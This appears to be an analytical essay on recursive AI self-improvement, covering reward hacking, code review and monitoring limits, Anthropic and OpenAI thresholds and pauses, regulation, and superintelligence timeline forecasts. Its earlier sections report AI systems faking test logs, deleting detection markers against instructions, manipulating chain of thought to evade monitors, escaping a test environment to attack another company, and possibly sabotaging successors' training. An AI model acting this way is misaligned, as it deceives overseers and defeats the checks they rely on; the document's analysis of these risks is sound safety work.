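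Sakana AI found that its Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, sometimes reported running tests that it had not run and wrote fake logs showing that they had passed. It then read those logs and treated them as evidence that its code worked. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this fault and scored each new version with a program that used special markers to detect invented results. Some versions improved, but another removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the program reported success when the fault was still there. The researchers caught this because the system records every change.

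The more changes an automated research system tests, the more likely it is to keep one that exploits a flaw in its scoring program. Suppose one in 100 proposed changes exploits such a flaw, and these changes always score highest. If the system tests ten changes and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps an exploit is about 10%. If it tests 200, the chance is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). An agent that makes up for poor research taste by running more experiments therefore needs a better scoring program than a person who runs only a few.

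People can repair a flawed test if it stays the same while they look for the flaw, but this is much harder when the AI system helps write the test. Suppose a model grades research reports and gives slightly higher scores to confident ones. Its successor learns from those grades to write more confidently, then becomes the grader for the next model. Scores rise each time, although nobody decided that confidence mattered more than accuracy. Comparing each model with the previous one won't reveal the problem, because the grading standard changes along with the models.

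The usual remedy is a set of tests that no version can see or edit, with people checking some of the results. This approach may become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company can't guarantee that its safety case will hold, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

Reward hacking that makes a model worse at real work is partly self-correcting, because customers complain, training runs fail, and the company goes back to an earlier version. Such errors slow AI self-improvement, but they would stop it only if finding them took more effort than the new models saved.

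### More code than people can read

Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code with Claude. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. The company must then let code wait, review it less carefully or have AI review it.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before it joins the shared code. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. This is an improvement, since expert engineers had missed all of them. But if Anthropic writes eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, catching a third would still leave more than five times as many bugs as before. The test covered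 mistakes made by people, and Claude may be worse at catching the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself, because the writer and the reviewer share the same blind spots.

Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. But staff would also intervene less if they had started checking less closely, so the trend alone doesn't show that review remains adequate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

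OpenAI relies on AI to monitor its agents. Small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the models it covers. This one-time increase is manageable because the supply of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, which adds 20% in about two months.

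The larger risk is that monitoring stops working. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be "increasingly" limited by "confidence in monitoring". One of the main monitoring methods is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its own chain of thought, and models can now complete some complex tasks without writing one. Weak monitoring will limit the loop only if companies hold back models they can't monitor. If they go ahead anyway, they will just know less about what happens in the loop.

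### How a flaw could pass to the next model

A model that helps build its successor may write training examples, grade the successor's answers, choose which experiments to report or review the training code. A fault in the model's goals could pass to the successor through any of these tasks, even if the model isn't trying to preserve the fault. For instance, a model that exaggerates its successes may write examples in which other agents do the same, and then give those examples high marks.

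Whether such a fault spreads depends on how much of it survives each round of training. Suppose a model misreports one in 1,000 failed experiments. If each successor does this 1.5 times as often as the model before it, the rate passes 10% after twelve generations. If training instead cuts the rate by a third each time, it falls below one in 100,000 over the same period. The first few generations might not show which trend a company is on, and Anthropic says it may prove impossible to build the tools that would tell them apart.

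A model could also pass on its goals deliberately. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work. According to the policy, the main near-term concern is models used inside AI companies, which could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence of their safety. A model would do this only if it had that goal, could hide it and had an opportunity to act on it. There is more evidence for the opportunity than for the goal, since companies already use agents throughout their research.

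Milder misbehaviour is well documented. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after seeing models take actions their users didn't want in order to finish hard tasks. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases show that agents sometimes cross boundaries people have set, though neither shows a model passing a goal to its successor.

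A flaw in a model's goals might not stop the loop. A model with the wrong goals could still be excellent at improving training methods, so each successor would be more capable but no safer. Inherited misalignment therefore counts against premise 7 only if it damages the research or if people notice it and stop the loop. If neither happens, the loop could produce a misaligned superintelligence, the most dangerous form of the bootstrap argument's conclusion.

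### Whether safety research can keep pace

The main reply is that automated researchers can work on alignment as well as capabilities. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so safeguards would improve as the models do. The best evidence so far is the weak-to-strong supervision project, in which Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers, though only on a problem that people had chosen and could score.

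The most important alignment problems are hard to score. Agents can measure how well a student model learns from a flawed teacher because the researchers have the right answers, but nobody has the right answers for whether a new model will behave well once it has more power than its supervisors. Agents can also speed up research only if people can trust the results, and the research itself has to help establish whether the agents are trustworthy. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the safety analysis, including a check for whether AI systems have tampered with that analysis.

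Pachocki argues that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences. He also says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Kahn calls the case for racing ahead circular, because the proposed response to the danger of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The two positions conflict if only stronger models can build the defences, but if today's models can do useful defensive work, a company could use them for that while delaying stronger ones.

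OpenAI warns that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. Anthropic mentions the more hopeful possibility that models might be wise enough to halt development themselves if they couldn't solve alignment, but a company that relied on this would already be trusting the models' judgement.

### Where the companies drew their lines

The leading companies have written down in advance which signs of self-improvement should trigger stronger precautions. The table takes OpenAI's thresholds from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise.

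| | Anthropic | OpenAI, "Critical" level |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | A research agent better than human scientists |
| Speed | Twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Planned response | More security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review | Halt further development until adequate safeguards are specified |

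At both companies, a model only has to meet either the ability test or the speed test. OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, which a model reaches if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of progress into one, not as doubling the gain in effective compute. In its policy's example, compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

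If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, the company would be at its own threshold but far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

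Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued that METR's findings showed the company had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress.

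A threshold that includes expected progress can give an earlier warning than one based only on benchmark scores, which reflect research done months before. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company commits to measures such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and it says it can't promise to follow them alone. Earlier versions of the policy promised to reduce risks to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. Anthropic changed this because it thinks that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. The threshold therefore serves as a warning,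 and whether it also slows or stops development depends partly on other companies.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can interrupt its own research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that training runs used to execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

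On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra models because of evidence of possibly critical hacking abilities. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. OpenAI's published percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

Those experiments may have been less useful than the Astra experiments they replaced, so the restriction could still have slowed progress at the frontier. But a limit on only the strongest model leaves a company free to improve everything else, including the methods it will use once the limit ends. OpenAI says discussions of pacing should therefore also cover what happens to the computing power.

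In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls that followed, including a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. By then the company had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Unlike a single pause, such checks could slow every round of improvement.

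During OpenAI's August slowdown, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult.

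### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They called on Washington to back work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta when it appeared, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

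Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait would matter more if the loop was already running fast. If a new generation takes six months, adding two or three months cuts the pace by a quarter to a third. If AI had shortened a generation to one month, the same wait would cut the pace by two-thirds to three-quarters. However good their AI researchers became, companies could complete at most four to six generations a year. This is the kind of minimum generation time that Ord thinks would prevent runaway growth, but set by law.

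A company could get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a "much stronger" model. Regulators would need a measure of the total gain, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under that proposal, every company would have to show that its safeguards work before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model.

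Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, because a company with billions of dollars can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would mostly have the opposite effect, since it would hold back the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. How much the plan favoured large companies would depend on whether its other requirements also covered small developers.

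Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a better product can harm their customers. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. A law that required every company to wait would avoid much of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with one another.

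The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would catch up, and no American law would bind developers in other countries. A company that is three months ahead and waits 90 days alone gives up its whole lead. If leads compound, the company may never regain it. Anthropic says that a pause by one company would change who is in front but wouldn't give the world a wider process for deciding what to do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirmation that the company won't slow itself down alone, except by accepting outside evaluators.

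Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Inspectors would also have to detect secret training runs, which are much easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that have many other purposes. Arms-control treaties have solved comparable problems, but Anthropic notes that the inspection systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

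## Forecasts built on the argument

Nobody knows whether companies or governments will slow AI development, so many forecasters estimate how soon superintelligence could arrive if they don't. The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster. In August 2026, the group clarified that it assumes in its dates that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It therefore takes the part of premise 7 about restraint for granted, and its dates depend on how it treats the other premises.

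### How the model produces a date

The group uses three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated coder.** A leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** The company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

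Reaching the automated coder depends on premise 2 holding for programming. Reaching the superhuman researcher also depends on premise 3, and reaching the last milestone depends on premise 6. Premises 4 and 5 determine how quickly one milestone follows another.

The group's computer model simulates the growth of effective compute, and AI reaches each milestone when effective compute passes the level required for it. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) lists the model's three stages as automating coding, automating research taste and the intelligence explosion. As AI takes over more of the research, methods improve faster and the next milestone comes sooner.

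Forecasters still have to decide how capable an automated coder must be. The group first used METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his required time horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo et al.). He assumes that horizons double every four months, so this change alone moves his forecast date for an automated coder about six months earlier.

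By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that useless AI counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

months until automated coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

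That gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting value. The same calculation gives May 2029 with METR's figure of 1.2, and September 2027 with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The full model also lets AI speed up its own development along the way. The table shows the overall forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
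|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are later partly because he allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He did the same with the previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. He chose a median of 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth. He also suspects that a shortage of data could slow progress.

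A third method extrapolates company revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

The group became well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year. Their median estimates were later, because the process could take much longer than expected but not much less time. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

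In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) checked their scenario against events and found that progress on its quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but scores on a bug-fixing benchmark had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. The speedup that AI gives to AI research, the measure closest to the bootstrap argument, was also behind the prediction. Their estimate of it for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

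At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

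Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. New evidence is a good reason to change a forecast, but one that changes by two years in eight months can't be precise to within a few months.

### The November update

The largest change came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

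The group's reconstruction of the trend in *AI 2027* reached 1.7 around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. By this measure, the world was about five months ahead of the scenario in November, though it had seemed to be behind in August. The August comparison averaged many measures, including revenue and benchmark scores, while the November one used only AI's effect on the pace of progress.

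The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
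| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

In a simple model by Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who estimated how large a software intelligence explosion might be, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year. The model assumes that software alone can sustain an explosion, so its result depends on premise 5.

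All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They tried to work out why their August model had been wrong but reached no firm answer.

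The methods are less independent than the table suggests, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company. The February date is the most fragile because it assumes the 1.7 is correct, using only the few simulations in which AI's effect was large enough. Under the August model, the chance that AI was having so large an effect starts at 4%. To raise that to 50%, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the effect were real as if it weren't. The 1.7 also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which outsiders can't check.

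### Doubts about premises 4 and 6

Some critics of the economist-style models behind these dates build such models themselves. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the group gives AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, which is a dispute about premise 4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but didn't rule out more compute for experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt predicts that if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its past trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would also have had good reason to provide that compute, since researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments.

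Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of headcount for the best agents. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. But the survey compared the best agents with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever that model already contributed.

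The objection to premise 6 is more important. The group's model assumes that more AI research is enough to get from a superhuman researcher to top-expert-dominating AI, but people who expect superintelligence later often think this step also needs data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so someone could accept every number in its assessment and still expect a long wait between the last two milestones.

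Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He is cautious mainly about premise 5, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo and Christiano on premise 5

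Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They discussed the difference with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Erdil says they disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Such an explosion would require the gains to continue through many tenfold increases, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months, and he thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. Most of his earlier estimates of r were also too uncertain to show whether progress would accelerate.

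Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, so he still expects AI to transform the economy within a working lifetime. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. On premise 6, he replies that once research accelerates, AI will soon stop needing huge amounts of data and will learn quickly from any kind of experience.

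Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Erdil attributes his disagreement with Christiano, too, to premise 5. Christiano would prefer to make premise 7 false by having companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

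### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. His evidence included Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but progress in mathematics was a larger part of it.

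Patel mainly addresses premise 3. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask profound questions, and he thinks AI research needs that ability even less than mathematics does. Settling hundreds of routine conjectures adds a limited amount to mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs. But an AI company mostly wants methods that make training cheaper or models better, so hundreds of routine improvements could be very valuable to it.

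This is a good reason to expect AI to make many small improvements, but a proof is much easier to check than a change to a frontier training run. Agents also did badly in the shadow evaluations. Cindy Wu, a reader of the essay, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't exploit. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) proposes several measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would help, but testing a new training method on them still takes chips.

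On premise 6, Patel argues that better learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers developed the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. He also cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic data. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other subjects. The study is useful evidence about learning from text, but provides little evidence about skills that people rarely write down.

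### Expert surveys

Larger groups of forecasters have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey about when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) in 2047. The median superforecaster put the chance of it happening this century at 80%, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

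These dates aren't directly comparable with those for a superhuman AI researcher. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematics results and METR's assessment, and its milestone depends heavily on premise 6. An AI that excelled at AI research but couldn't match a good hospital manager would not meet the milestone.

The panel's shorter-range predictions were probably too cautious. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and eight-hour tasks by 2030. Naam's estimate from benchmark scores had already reached 26.7 hours by September. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were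 slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

Caution seems more justified for real work than for benchmarks. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times what agents managed in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times what they managed in Google's.
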